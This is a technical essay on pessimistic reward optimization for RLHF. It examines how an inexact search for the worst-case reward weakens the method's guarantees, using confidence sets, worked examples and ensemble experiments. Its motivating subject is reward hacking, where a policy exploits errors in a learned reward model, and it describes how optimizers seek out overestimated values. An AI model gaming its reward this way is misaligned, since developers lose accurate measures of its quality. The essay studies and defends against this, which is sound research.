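# Pessimistic reward optimization when the worst-case reward is found only approximately

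## What does a pessimism guarantee promise, and where does the worst-case reward enter?

Pessimistic reward optimization trains a policy (a rule, such as a language model, that chooses responses or actions) from human preferences when the data leave the true reward partly undetermined. It keeps every reward function that fits the preference data well, rather than a single estimate, evaluates each candidate policy under the reward function least favourable to it, and selects the policy with the highest resulting value. The method offers a mathematical guarantee about the selected policy, but the guarantee depends on finding the least favourable reward function for each candidate, and with neural reward models practitioners can usually only search for it.

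### From comparisons to a fitted reward

The raw material is a set of N pairwise comparisons. A labeller looks at two responses to a prompt and marks the better one. The usual statistical model of such answers, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each response τ a true reward r*(τ) and sets

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₀) = σ(r*(τ₁) − r*(τ₀)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

If two responses have equal rewards, the labeller is equally likely to pick either one, and if the rewards differ by 2, the labeller picks the better response about 88% of the time. Developers fit a reward model r̂ by maximum likelihood, choosing the function that makes the labellers' recorded choices most probable. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then train the policy to score highly on r̂.

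Too much of that training leads to overoptimization, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the regime where increasing the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. Gao and colleagues had earlier measured the effect using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold reward rose and then fell. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this pattern is consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

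Part of the cause is a selection effect. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, isolated it in a simple setting where the learner chooses once among several actions and noisy rewards are observed directly. If the learner estimates each action's reward by its sample average, rarely tried actions have the noisiest estimates. A greedy policy picks the action with the highest estimate, so it tends to pick one that looks good only because its few trials happened to give high rewards.

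*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives a preference version with four actions. Of n comparisons, n − 1 are between the same two poor actions, and the remaining one compares one of them with a better action. A labeller who follows the model gets this last comparison wrong with probability above 0.26, and more comparisons of the two poor actions cannot correct the mistake. The policy that maximizes the fitted reward therefore has an expected loss of at least 0.1 for every n > 1. On the same problem, the loss of a pessimistic policy falls as 1/√n with high probability.

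### The confidence set and the max-min rule

How wide should the net of plausible rewards be? Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, answer with the likelihood itself. Let G be a class of candidate reward functions, for instance all networks of a given architecture, and let L(r) be the log-likelihood of the recorded answers under r. The confidence set is

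R = { r in G : L(r) ≥ L(r̂) − ζ },

where the slack ζ sets how much worse than the best fit a reward may do and still count as plausible. The pessimistic value of a policy π is its lowest value over this set, measured against a known reference policy or data distribution:

V(π) = min over r in R of ( E_π[r] − E_ref[r] ).

The max-min rule returns the policy π̂ with the highest V(π). The inner step is to find the minimizing reward for a given π. This reward generally changes with the policy, because a reward that gives low scores to one way of answering may give high scores to another. The inner step therefore has to be solved again for each candidate policy.

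We subtract the reference term, E_ref[r], because preference data determine only differences in reward. Adding 10 to the reward of every response leaves every Bradley-Terry probability unchanged, so r and r + 10 fit the data equally well. Minimizing E_π[r] alone would therefore mix the policy's merits with an arbitrary offset, which the subtraction cancels. The true value of a policy, J*(π), is likewise its expected true reward minus that of the reference policy.

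### The FREEHAND guarantee

Zhan and colleagues call their algorithm FREEHAND. It fits r̂ by maximum likelihood, builds R, and returns the max-min policy. Their first theorem compares the result with a comparator policy π_c, which can be any policy one would like to match, including the best one. With probability at least 1 − δ,

J*(π_c) − J*(π̂) ≤ C · κ · √( c · log(M/δ) / N ).

Here N is the number of comparisons and c is a universal constant. Halving the bound takes roughly four times as much data. M, a bracketing number, is the number of meaningfully different preference models in the class G at resolution 1/N. For linear rewards with d parameters, log M grows roughly in proportion to d.

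The factor κ is the inverse of the smallest slope of the link function σ over the possible reward gaps. Where σ is flat, large differences in reward produce almost the same labels, so the labels carry little information. κ grows quickly with the reward range, from about 5 when rewards lie between 0 and 1 to about 150 when they lie between 0 and 5.

The remaining quantity, C, is the coverage coefficient. Each candidate reward r has some error on the reward gap between two responses. C is the largest possible ratio, over all candidate rewards, of the average error on pairs drawn from the comparator and the reference to the root-mean-square error on pairs drawn like the data, or zero if that ratio is never positive. When C is small, a reward function that is accurate on the data must also be accurate about how the comparator differs from the reference. If the comparator produces responses of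 a kind that the data never contain, C can be infinite, in which case the bound guarantees nothing. Only the comparator needs coverage, so poor coverage of other policies does not weaken the guarantee.

Even this can be hard to satisfy for long responses. In the worst case, C depends on how much likelier the comparator is than the data to produce a whole sequence of steps, and that ratio can be exponentially larger than the ratio for any single step. Zhan and colleagues proved lower bounds showing that good coverage of individual steps is not enough when labellers judge whole sequences.

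The theorem requires that the true reward lie in G, that rewards be bounded, and that the learner be able to compute what a policy would earn under any given reward function. The slack ζ must also be of order log(M/δ), which is large enough for R to contain r* with high probability. The rest of the argument assumes that it does.

### Three differences, one of which needs the exact minimum

The proof adds and subtracts the pessimistic values of the two policies:

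J*(π_c) − J*(π̂) = [ J*(π_c) − V(π_c) ] + [ V(π_c) − V(π̂) ] + [ V(π̂) − J*(π̂) ].

The opening bracket is the comparator's error: how much pessimism undervalues the policy one hopes to match. The middle one is policy selection, and it is at most zero because π̂ has the highest pessimistic value of all policies. The last is the returned policy's error, the amount by which the method overrates its own choice. It too is at most zero: r* belongs to R, V(π̂) is the minimum over R, and a minimum cannot exceed the value at any one member. What survives is

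J*(π_c) − J*(π̂) ≤ J*(π_c) − V(π_c).

**Only the bound on the returned policy's error relies on the inner minimum being exact.** It is not enough for r* to be in the confidence set. If the inner step stops at another plausible reward that gives π̂ a higher value than r* does, the value it reports for π̂ exceeds J*(π̂), and nothing else in the argument corrects the overestimate. The selection effect also contributes to this error term, because the procedure selects π̂ for its high estimated value. In their analogous decomposition for offline reinforcement learning, Jin and colleagues call the corresponding term spurious correlation, and the purpose of pessimism is to remove it.

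The same algebra applies when rewards are observed directly instead of inferred from preferences. In *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓ_p Confidence Sets*, Li, Ma and Srebro (2022) use the same three differences and point out that any set containing the truth yields a pessimistic value. The shape of the set affects only the size of the comparator's error.

The preference data are used to bound that error, the statistical term. Zhan and colleagues first show that every reward in R predicts the labeller's answers almost as well as r* does. The squared difference between the two rewards' predicted probabilities, averaged over pairs like those in the data, is of order log(M/δ)/N. Dividing a difference in probabilities by the smallest slope of σ bounds the corresponding difference in reward gaps, which introduces κ. The coefficient C then relates the error on the data to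 the error on the comparator. The argument applies to every reward in R, including the worst one for π_c, so the theorem follows.

A corollary is that the learned policy does at least as well as the reference, however few comparisons there are, provided that R contains r*. The reference policy has value zero under every reward, so its pessimistic value is zero. The best pessimistic value is therefore at least zero, and J*(π̂) ≥ V(π̂) ≥ 0. Because of this guarantee, Zhan and colleagues recommend taking the data distribution as the reference, so that the method never does worse than the behaviour it learned from. Like the theorem, the corollary depends on J*(π̂) ≥ V(π̂), and therefore on the exact minimum.

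### Linear rewards: the minimum has a formula

In one important case nobody has to search. Zhu and colleagues assume that the reward is linear, r(τ) = θ·φ(τ), where φ is a known list of d features (in a language model, typically the output of the network with its last layer removed) and only the weights θ are unknown. Their confidence set is an ellipsoid around the fitted weights θ̂,

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ A (θ − θ̂) ≤ f², with A = Σ + λI.

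The matrix Σ averages the outer products of the feature differences in the compared pairs, so it shows which directions the data cover. The small constant λ keeps A invertible, and the radius f shrinks roughly as √(d/N) for a suitable λ.

Let x be the average features of the policy minus those of the reference. Writing θ = θ̂ + u, the policy's relative value is x·θ̂ + x·u, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives the smallest x·u that the ellipsoid allows. It is reached at u = −f A⁻¹x / √(xᵀA⁻¹x), and therefore

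V(π) = x·θ̂ − f · √(xᵀA⁻¹x).

The worst-case value is the estimated value minus the radius times a norm, which is large when the policy differs from the reference in directions that the comparisons rarely covered. This formula gives the exact minimum, so the inner gap (the reported value minus the true minimum) is zero. Zhu and colleagues also restrict the length of θ, which makes their set smaller than the full ellipsoid. The formula can then fall below the true minimum, but this does no harm because the returned policy's error stays at or below zero.

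A two-action example from the paper shows the effect of the reference term. The actions have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), and all comparisons are between these two actions. Their features differ by (0, 1), so the data provide no information about the first coordinate, which they share. With λ = 0.01 and no reference, the norm for the first action is about 10, and it grows without limit as λ goes to zero. Subtracting the second action's features reduces the norm to just under 1.

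*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) restates the resulting guarantee for prompts and responses. For any comparator, the shortfall is at most 2f times the norm of the feature difference between comparator and reference. The factor of 2 appears because the true weights and the worst-case weights may each lie a distance f from the estimate, on opposite sides. The norm plays the same role as C in the guarantee for FREEHAND. Zhu and colleagues proved that, over problems with bounded coverage, no method can improve on their rate by more than a constant factor.

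### Neural rewards: a search takes the formula's place

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) still makes the linear assumption, using features from a fixed encoder. Once training also changes the features, the ellipsoid no longer describes well which rewards are consistent with the data. Zhu and colleagues extended their estimation bound to nonlinear rewards, but the extended bound contains a curvature term that does not shrink with more data, and they note that their algorithm may not be directly implementable for a neural network.

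The likelihood-based set of FREEHAND fixes the statistical problem, since its guarantee improves with N for very general reward classes, but the worst-case reward no longer has a formula. For each policy, the inner step now requires the global minimum over all networks whose likelihood is within ζ of the best. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this problem would be benign if we optimized over reward functions directly, because the objective is linear in r and the log-likelihood is concave. But networks depend nonlinearly on their weights, so neither property holds when we optimize over the weights.

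Zhan and colleagues say that the max-min step is "computationally hard in general", and they suggest using a penalized version, trained by gradient steps, in practice. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites their work and also describes explicit confidence sets with general function classes as computationally hard to handle. If the reward found by gradient steps lies inside R, it gives the policy a value of at least V(π), so an incomplete search can only overestimate V(π), and the bound on the returned policy's error does not allow for overestimates.

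## How much does an error in the inner step cost the final policy?

We can find how much an overestimate in the inner step worsens the final policy by repeating the proof for the exact case with the reported value in place of the true minimum.

### The proof with a computed value

Given a policy π, the approximate adversary returns a reward r̃ from the confidence set R that may not be the minimizing one. The computed value is Ṽ(π) = E_π[r̃] − E_ref[r̃], and the inner gap is ε(π) = Ṽ(π) − V(π), which cannot be negative because r̃ belongs to R and V(π) is the minimum over R. The search over policies is usually inexact too. Let ω be the outer gap, the amount by which the returned policy π̂ falls short of the highest computed value, so that Ṽ(π̂) ≥ Ṽ(π) − ω for every policy π. The derivation treats both expectations as exact. Zhan and colleagues note that in practice, replacing the reference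 term with an average over the data adds an error of order √(log(1/δ)/N).

Li, Ma and Srebro use the pessimism of their value estimate only to bound the last of the three differences. The identity itself holds for any estimate, including Ṽ:

J*(π_c) − J*(π̂) = [ J*(π_c) − Ṽ(π_c) ] + [ Ṽ(π_c) − Ṽ(π̂) ] + [ Ṽ(π̂) − J*(π̂) ].

Now replace Ṽ by V + ε where that helps:

- J*(π_c) − Ṽ(π_c) = J*(π_c) − V(π_c) − ε(π_c), by the definition of the inner gap.
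- Ṽ(π_c) − Ṽ(π̂) ≤ ω, by the definition of the outer gap.
- Ṽ(π̂) − J*(π̂) = V(π̂) − J*(π̂) + ε(π̂) ≤ ε(π̂), because r* lies in R and so V(π̂) ≤ J*(π̂).

Adding the three lines gives

J*(π_c) − J*(π̂) ≤ [ J*(π_c) − V(π_c) ] + ω + ε(π̂) − ε(π_c).

The bracket is the statistical term of the exact guarantee. With ε and ω at zero, the exact guarantee comes back.

The inner gap at the returned policy enters the bound once, with a coefficient of one, because it is already an error in a policy's value. Errors in the fitted reward, by contrast, are multiplied by κ and C. The coefficient on the inner gap cannot be smaller in general, since the two sides of the bound are equal when r* is the worst-case reward for π̂ and the computed value of π̂ is exactly ω below the comparator's.

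The gap itself can still be large. In directions that the comparisons rarely cover, a reward can fit the data almost exactly as well as the minimizer does and still give π a much higher value.

Robust optimization, which looks for solutions that hold up under every parameter in an uncertainty set, has results of the same form. *Online First-Order Framework for Robust Convex Optimization* (Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan, 2016) studies constraints that must hold for every such parameter. If the search finds the worst violation to within a tolerance t and returns a value of at most e − t, the true worst violation is at most e, so the inexact search adds at most t to the bound. *Oracle-Based Robust Optimization via Online Learning* (Ben-Tal, Koren and colleagues, 2014) proves a bound of four times the tolerance for a method that returns the average of its successive solutions. Two of the four parts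 come from the inexact search for the worst case, one from an equally inexact solver for the ordinary problem, and one from stopping after finitely many rounds. The uncertainty set in the second paper need not be convex, which is encouraging for neural rewards, but both papers assume that the search reaches its tolerance, which is a separate problem.

The term −ε(π_c) helps the method, because overestimating the comparator's value raises the estimated value another policy needs to be chosen over it. If the gap were the same for every policy, the two gap terms would cancel and the ranking would be exact. But a constant positive gap is impossible when the reference policy is a candidate, because the reference has value zero under every reward, so its gap is always zero. Since ε(π_c) is usually unknown, the practical choice is to drop the term and accept a slightly weaker bound.

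More preference data shrinks the statistical term, but not necessarily ε(π̂), the gap at the returned policy. The bound keeps the 1/√N rate of the FREEHAND guarantee only if this gap also falls at that rate. Otherwise, the bound levels off at ω + ε(π̂) as the number of comparisons N grows.

### Two policies, one lenient adversary

Suppose candidate policy A stays close to the responses in the data, while candidate policy B strays further. Under the fitted reward, A's value is 1.0 above the reference and B's is 2.0 above it. Under the plausible rewards, each value can differ from its estimate by up to a certain width, which is 0.2 for A and 2.5 for B. For linear rewards, the width is the penalty in the ellipsoid formula. The pessimistic values are 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 for A and 2.0 − 2.5 = −0.5 for B, so the exact method returns A.

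Now suppose that the adversary starts at the fitted reward and moves towards the worst case, but covers only a share of the distance.

| Share of the width found | Computed value of A | Computed value of B | Returned policy | Inner gap at the returned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 2.00 | B | 2.50 |
| 40% | 0.92 | 1.00 | B | 1.50 |
| 60% | 0.88 | 0.50 | A | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0.80 | −0.50 | A | 0.00 |

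The choice flips where 1.0 − 0.2s = 2.0 − 2.5s, which is at s = 1.0/2.3, or about 43%. Below that share, the search lowers the reported numbers, but the method still returns the same policy as standard RLHF, which uses the fitted reward and no adversary. The gap at the returned policy drops from about 1.41 just below 43% to about 0.11 just above it. A small improvement in the adversary can therefore matter a great deal if it moves s past 43%, but otherwise it doesn't change the policy.

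We can check the inequality at 40%, with A as the comparator and ω = 0. A's true value is at most 1.2, so its statistical term is at most 0.4. Adding ε(B) = 1.5 and subtracting ε(A) = 0.12 gives a bound of 1.78. In the worst case, A is worth 1.2 and B is worth −0.5, a loss of 1.70. The 0.08 difference is the margin by which B won, which the bound leaves out.

B's true value could be as high as 4.5, so someone willing to gamble might still prefer it. But the method was supposed to rank policies by their worst plausible value, and it ranked B on a worst case of 1.00 when the data are consistent with a value as low as −0.5.

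*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) analyses algorithms that subtract only a fraction α of the uncertainty penalty. Its bound adds 1 + α times the uncertainty of one good policy to 1 − α times the largest uncertainty of any policy. With α = 0.4, this gives the same figure as above: 1.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.78. The developer chooses α in these algorithms, but an adversary that always covers the same share of the width has the effect of a fixed α that nobody chose.

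For linear rewards, covering a share s of the width for every policy gives the same values as solving the inner step exactly over an ellipsoid of radius s·f instead of f. So even if the developer built a confidence set large enough to contain r*, the policy is trained as if the set were less than half as wide, and that smaller set may well exclude r*.

Extra data do not help if they cover the wrong responses. Suppose the developer collects a hundred times as many comparisons, all about responses like A's. A's width falls tenfold, from 0.2 to 0.02, and so does its statistical term, but B's width stays at 2.5. With an adversary that covers 40% of each width, A's value is now 0.992 and B's is 1.00, so B still wins.

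### The outer step seeks out large gaps

The computed value is the sum V(π) + ε(π), and maximizing a sum rewards either part. Let π° be the policy with the highest pessimistic value. The returned policy satisfies Ṽ(π̂) ≥ Ṽ(π°) − ω, and rearranging gives

ε(π̂) ≥ ε(π°) + [ V(π°) − V(π̂) ] − ω.

When the method returns π̂ instead of π°, the loss in pessimistic value is at most the amount by which π̂'s inner gap exceeds π°'s, plus ω. In the example, B's pessimistic value is 1.3 lower than A's, and its inner gap is 1.38 larger.

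A small average gap is therefore no evidence that the gap is small at the policy the outer step returns. With 99 policies like A and one like B, at 40% of the width, the average gap is about 0.13, but the gap at the returned policy is 1.5, eleven times as large. The effect can also occur without an outlier like B. Suppose that all policies have the same pessimistic value and that their gaps are independent and exponentially distributed with mean 0.1. The outer step then picks the policy with the largest gap, which is expected to be about 0.75 among a thousand policies and 1.44 among a million. Real policies resemble one another, so their gaps are not independent and the largest gap will usually grow more slowly, but a richer policy class still gives the outer step more gaps to choose from.

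Statisticians call this selection effect the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that it can occur even when the predictive model is highly accurate on its training data, and that complex policies with many inputs make it much worse. According to *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the estimated maximum is biased upwards at any fixed sample size even if each policy's evaluation is unbiased, and only an evaluator that errs on the low side can reduce the bias. An adversary that is too lenient on half the policies and too harsh on the other half would therefore still tend to overrate the selected policy.

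If the adversary stays inside R, its error on a policy is at most the spread of values that R allows for that policy, which is twice the width in the linear case. This limit is 0.4 for A and 5 for B. Poor search therefore does little harm on well-covered policies but can do great harm on poorly covered ones, which are the policies for which the method needs pessimism. Buckman and colleagues argue that in realistic problems, bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and the data leave the value of most policies uncertain. Their argument is about methods with no pessimism, but it also applies to whatever part of the uncertainty the adversary fails to find.

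Experiments in image classification provide evidence that an outer optimizer can exploit a weak inner search. In adversarial training, developers train a classifier on images altered to raise its loss as much as possible. A faster version finds the alteration with a single gradient step, which relies on a linear approximation of the loss. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) points out that this version can be optimized either by a classifier that resists all small alterations or by one whose loss the linear approximation fits so badly that the single step finds nothing harmful. In the paper's experiments, training did weaken the attack. When run against the trained classifiers, the single step produced images that even undefended classifiers could easily classify. The parallel with reward models is imperfect because a classifier's weights shape the surface that the attack searches, whereas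 a policy determines only which responses the adversary must mark down. The result therefore supports the mechanism but doesn't provide an estimate of its size for reward models.

A case from reinforcement learning looks much like policy B. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared learned value functions' estimates for policies trained on fixed data with the values those policies achieved. The estimates were too high on every task. On the humanoid tasks, D4PG, an algorithm that doesn't try to stay near the behaviour in the data, was estimated to produce the best policy but produced the worst. These value functions involved no adversary, so the finding is about selecting policies by inflated estimates, whatever caused the inflation.

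Only the returned policy's gap counts, so the adversary can be rough early in training. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) applies this to sequential decision problems with uncertain transition probabilities. Its algorithm solves the inner problem only to a set tolerance at each iteration, and a suitable sequence of tolerances allows quick policy updates at the start while preserving convergence. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) tightens the tolerance by at least a constant factor per iteration. Its method reaches a final error e in on the order of log(1/e) iterations, each with at most about log(1/e) gradient evaluations in the inner loop. Such schedules assume that the inner search can reach any tolerance if it runs long enough, which may not hold for a gradient search over neural rewards.

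### Matching the true reward is enough

The derivation bounded the last difference, Ṽ(π̂) − J*(π̂), by the inner gap, which is looser than necessary. If the adversary's reward gives π̂ no higher a value than r* does, this difference is zero or negative, and the shortfall is at most the statistical term plus ω, however far the adversary is from the minimum. The proof by Zhan and colleagues requires only this condition at the returned policy.

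Suppose B's true value in the example is 1.3. The adversary that covers 40% of the width gives B a value of 1.00, which is 1.5 above B's pessimistic value but 0.3 below its true value. Returning B then does no harm, since A is worth at most 1.2. If B's true value is instead 0.2, the same estimate is 0.8 too high, and returning B loses between 0.6 and 1.0 relative to A.

Li, Zhang and Jiang (2026) assume only this weaker requirement in *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent*, an analysis of offline reinforcement learning. They train a policy against a critic, a function that estimates the policy's value. They assume that, for any policy, the procedure that supplies the critic overstates the true value by at most a fixed tolerance. This assumption doesn't involve a minimum over a set. The tolerance is added to the bound on the final policy, as ε(π̂) is above. A second condition limits how far the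 critic may err on the low side, but only in situations that the comparator policy encounters.

The requirement is weaker, but nobody can check it from the preference data alone, because r* is unknown and could be any reward in R. The largest possible overestimate of π̂ across R is exactly ε(π̂), so a guarantee that holds whichever reward in R is the true one still requires finding the minimum.

For a single policy fixed in advance, there is some reason to expect that the true reward will rarely be close to the worst case. Suppose rewards are linear in d features, estimation errors are roughly normal and coverage is good. The ellipsoid must contain the errors in all d directions at once, so its radius is about √d times the typical error in any one direction. With 100 features, the error in a fixed policy's value is typically a tenth of the width, so an adversary that covers 40% of the width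 would nearly always give a value below the true one. But the outer step chooses π̂ after seeing the data, partly because its estimated value is high, and among many policies it can find one whose error is a large part of the width. In directions without coverage, the argument fails even for a fixed policy, because the comparisons don't constrain r* there.

### Three promises, three different losses

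Besides the comparison with π_c, exact pessimism guarantees that the returned policy is no worse than the reference and that its reported value is a lower bound on its true value. An inexact inner step affects each of these guarantees differently.

| Promise | Exact inner step | Adversary with inner gap ε |
|---|---|---|
| Competing with the comparator | J*(π_c) − J*(π̂) ≤ statistical term + ω | J*(π_c) − J*(π̂) ≤ statistical term + ω + ε(π̂) − ε(π_c) |
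| Not falling below the reference | J*(π̂) ≥ −ω | J*(π̂) ≥ −ω − ε(π̂) |
| Reported value as a lower bound | J*(π̂) ≥ V(π̂) | J*(π̂) ≥ Ṽ(π̂) − ε(π̂) |

The second row follows from the first if the reference is a candidate policy. The reference's true value, pessimistic value and inner gap are all zero, so setting π_c equal to it reduces the inequality to −J*(π̂) ≤ ω + ε(π̂). The comparator then has no gap to offset the gap at π̂. This is probably the most serious loss for a developer who wants to be sure that training has not made a model worse. In the two-policy example, the exact method returns A and guarantees an improvement of at least 0.8 over the reference. With an adversary that covers 40% of the width, the method returns B, which may be 0.5 worse than the reference.

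The third promise fails outright. In the example, the method reports 1.00 for a policy whose true value may be −0.5. Every reward in R gives an upper bound on the pessimistic value, so a search inside R approaches V(π̂) from above, but the developer needs a lower bound. Running the search longer can lower the reported number, but if the number stops falling, the developer can't tell from that alone whether the search found the true minimum or got stuck.

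Because this guarantee concerns a single policy, favorable errors at other policies cannot offset an error at this one. If the adversary's gaps at π̂ and π_c are nearly equal, the comparison between the two policies barely changes, but the reported value can still be wrong by the full gap. A method can therefore return a sensible policy and report a misleading value for it.

### Errors in the harsh direction

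An adversary can also return a value below V(π), but only by leaving the confidence set. For instance, it might lower rewards further than the data permit or choose a different plausible reward for each prompt. The average of the per-prompt minima is never higher than the minimum of the average, and it is usually lower because the worst reward in R can differ between prompts.

The inner gap is then negative, and the derivation goes through without change. At the returned policy the error does no damage, since Ṽ(π̂) ≤ V(π̂) ≤ J*(π̂). The reported value remains a valid lower bound. The reference still has a computed value of zero if the adversary applies the same reward to both sides of the subtraction, so the returned policy still cannot fall more than ω below it. All of the cost appears at the comparator, where −ε(π_c) is now positive:

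J*(π_c) − J*(π̂) ≤ [ J*(π_c) − V(π_c) ] + |ε(π_c)| + ω.

Suppose the adversary in the example overshoots and subtracts 150% of each width. Its estimates are then 0.70 for A and −1.75 for B, so A still wins, and the guarantee against A weakens by 0.1. Overshooting more for some policies than for others can do more damage. If the adversary estimates −0.6 for A and the correct −0.5 for B, both fall below the reference at zero. If the reference is among the candidates, the method returns it. The developer then loses an improvement of between 0.8 and 1.2, but still gets a known policy and an accurate value for it.

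Buckman and colleagues prove a tight bound that shows the asymmetry for any procedure that maximizes a stand-in for the true objective. Underestimation counts only at the choice that makes the bound smallest, so it is enough for one good policy not to be severely undervalued. Overestimation counts at its largest value over all choices, because the bound must hold before anyone knows which policy the outer step will return. Once π̂ is known, the gap at π̂ can replace this maximum and may be much smaller. A developer choosing between an adversary that is sometimes too lenient and one that is sometimes too harsh should therefore check the lenient one at the policy that training returned and the harsh one at the policy worth competing with.

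## Which approximate adversaries are too lenient, and by how much?

Developers usually approximate the inner step by training a few reward models and using the lowest value among them, by running gradient steps on the weights of a neural reward model, or by applying an exact formula to estimated inputs. All three methods tend to overestimate V(π), but for different reasons and by very different amounts.

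### How much of the width a small ensemble finds

An ensemble is a group of K reward models trained with different random seeds or on different data. The adversary computes a policy's value under each member and returns the lowest. If every member belongs to the confidence set R, the inner gap is positive unless some member gives the policy a value as low as the worst reward in R does.

With linear rewards we can estimate the gap. Suppose that the members are K random points on the surface of the ellipsoid. We can write each as θ̂ + f·A^(−1/2)v, where v is a unit vector with d components. The policy's value under that member is its estimated value plus the width times the component of v along one direction, which depends on the policy. For the worst-case reward, this component is −1. For a random unit vector, it is roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, because the vector's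 length is spread over d directions. Therefore

share of the width found ≈ m_K / √d,

where m_K is the expected maximum of K independent standard normal variables. For five members m_K is 1.16, so with d = 1,000 they find 1.16/31.6, or 3.7% of the width.

| Members | m_K | d = 100 | d = 1,000 | d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 12% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15% | 4.9% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 25% | 7.9% | 2.5% |
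| 1,000 | 3.24 | 32% | 10% | 3.2% |

Retraining produces much the same result as random placement. If members differ through sampling noise, each is off by about one typical error in every direction. Combined, these errors put it about √d typical errors from the fit, which is roughly the ellipsoid's radius. The member is then about as far from the fit as the worst-case reward, but almost all of that distance lies in directions that don't affect the policy's value.

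Adding members helps very slowly, because m_K grows no faster than √(2 log K). In the two-policy example, the method returned the right policy only when the adversary found at least about 43% of the width. Reaching that share takes more than 100,000 members when d = 100 and more than 10⁴⁰ when d = 1,000.

Ensembles do better if we ask only that the reported value not exceed the true one. They fail this test only when every member overrates the policy, meaning the true value is the lowest. Suppose the members scatter around the fitted reward as widely as the fitted reward scatters around r*. Relative to the fit, the true value and the K members' values then behave like K + 1 draws from the same distribution, so the true value is the lowest with probability 1/(K + 1), or 17% for five members. If the members learn from separate data, their errors are independent, and the chance that all five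 are too high drops to 1/32, about 3%. These odds apply only to a policy fixed in advance, not to one the outer step selects.

### What experiments with ensembles caught and missed

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of three to ten reward models for language models, comparing the mean score, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two pessimistic rules reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions for both reinforcement learning and picking the best of several sampled responses, but they also found errors that ensembling did not remove. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles worked better when the members already differed before reward-model fine-tuning,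 but all members missed some of the same failures. The lowest-score rule could also do worse than the mean when the ensemble was small or its members were correlated.

Reward models that start from the same pretrained network may vary in only a few directions. In the directions where they all agree, their minimum doesn't indicate how low the policy's value could go.

Afrin and Shihab prove that such a shared error cannot be detected from the judges' scores alone. Each judge's score is the response's true quality plus that judge's error. Adding any function of the response to the quality and subtracting the same function from every judge's error changes the shared error but leaves all the scores the same, along with every measure of disagreement between the judges. A developer therefore needs outside evidence about quality to detect the shared error.

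Afrin and Shihab's measurements suggest that the shared part of the errors is large. The average of four judges was only about as accurate as the average of 1.5 independent judges. By their formula, this implies an average error correlation of about 0.56, which would limit even an unlimited panel to the worth of 1.8 independent judges. Only the unshared part of the errors affects how far the minimum falls below the average. In the stylized case, this multiplies the share found by √(1 − 0.56), so five members find about 2.5% of the width instead of 3.7%. The correlation may be an overestimate, though, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge, and they show that noise in that judge's scores looks exactly like an error that all the panel's judges share.

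Afrin and Shihab also tested whether the lowest-score rule picks better answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 grade-school maths problems, and five judges scored them. On 120 problems held back for testing, the answer with the highest minimum score was correct 10.8% of the time, against 10.0% for the highest mean and 7.5% for the best single judge. Neither difference from the mean was statistically clear. The lowest-score rule overstated the chosen answer's quality by more than the mean did. This is a weak test because the language model solved only about 3% of items. Choosing among 32 answers also optimizes against the judges' scores much less than training a policy does.

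Hahami and colleagues identify a further bias that arises even when the members are independent. They treat the reward of each response as uncertain, with distribution p, and let an adversary replace p by another distribution at a cost of β times the KL divergence between them (a measure of how much the two differ). The worst-case reward is then

−β log E_p[e^(−r/β)].

For large β, the worst-case reward is close to the mean. As β goes to zero, it approaches the lowest reward that p allows, which for an ensemble is the lowest member's score. Estimating the expectation from K members makes the result too high on average, because the logarithm is concave. If p is normal with standard deviation 1 and β is 0.1, the exact worst-case reward is 5 below the mean. The estimate cannot be lower than the lowest member, which for K = 5 is on average 1.16 below the mean, so the estimate is on average at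 least 3.8 too high. The exact value depends mostly on very low rewards, which five draws almost never include.

Hahami and colleagues suggest subtracting the estimated variance divided by 2β instead, which is exact for a normal distribution. But with five members the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%, and at small β the result can fall below every member's score, which would be too harsh.

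Varying the seed may add little to an ensemble of reward models. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) fine-tuned five reward models from the same 70-million-parameter network and trained a language-model policy on their mean score. A much larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The policy improved on the reference policy by 0.15, compared with 0.35 and 0.54 for two methods that use a single small reward model and penalize departures from the reference policy. Yet its score under the small reward model was the highest of the three. This suggests that the five models shared errors that the policy could exploit, though the experiment doesn't measure the gap for an ensemble minimum because it used the mean.

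### How large an ensemble needs to be

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) shows that an ensemble can be pessimistic enough to provably avoid over-optimization in the tabular setting, where each prompt-response pair has its own parameter. Its method, PEPO, builds on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. Each DPO policy implies a reward, β log(π/π_ref), up to a constant for each prompt. PEPO splits the comparisons into L disjoint subsets, trains one policy on each, and scores a response by the lowest of the L implied rewards.

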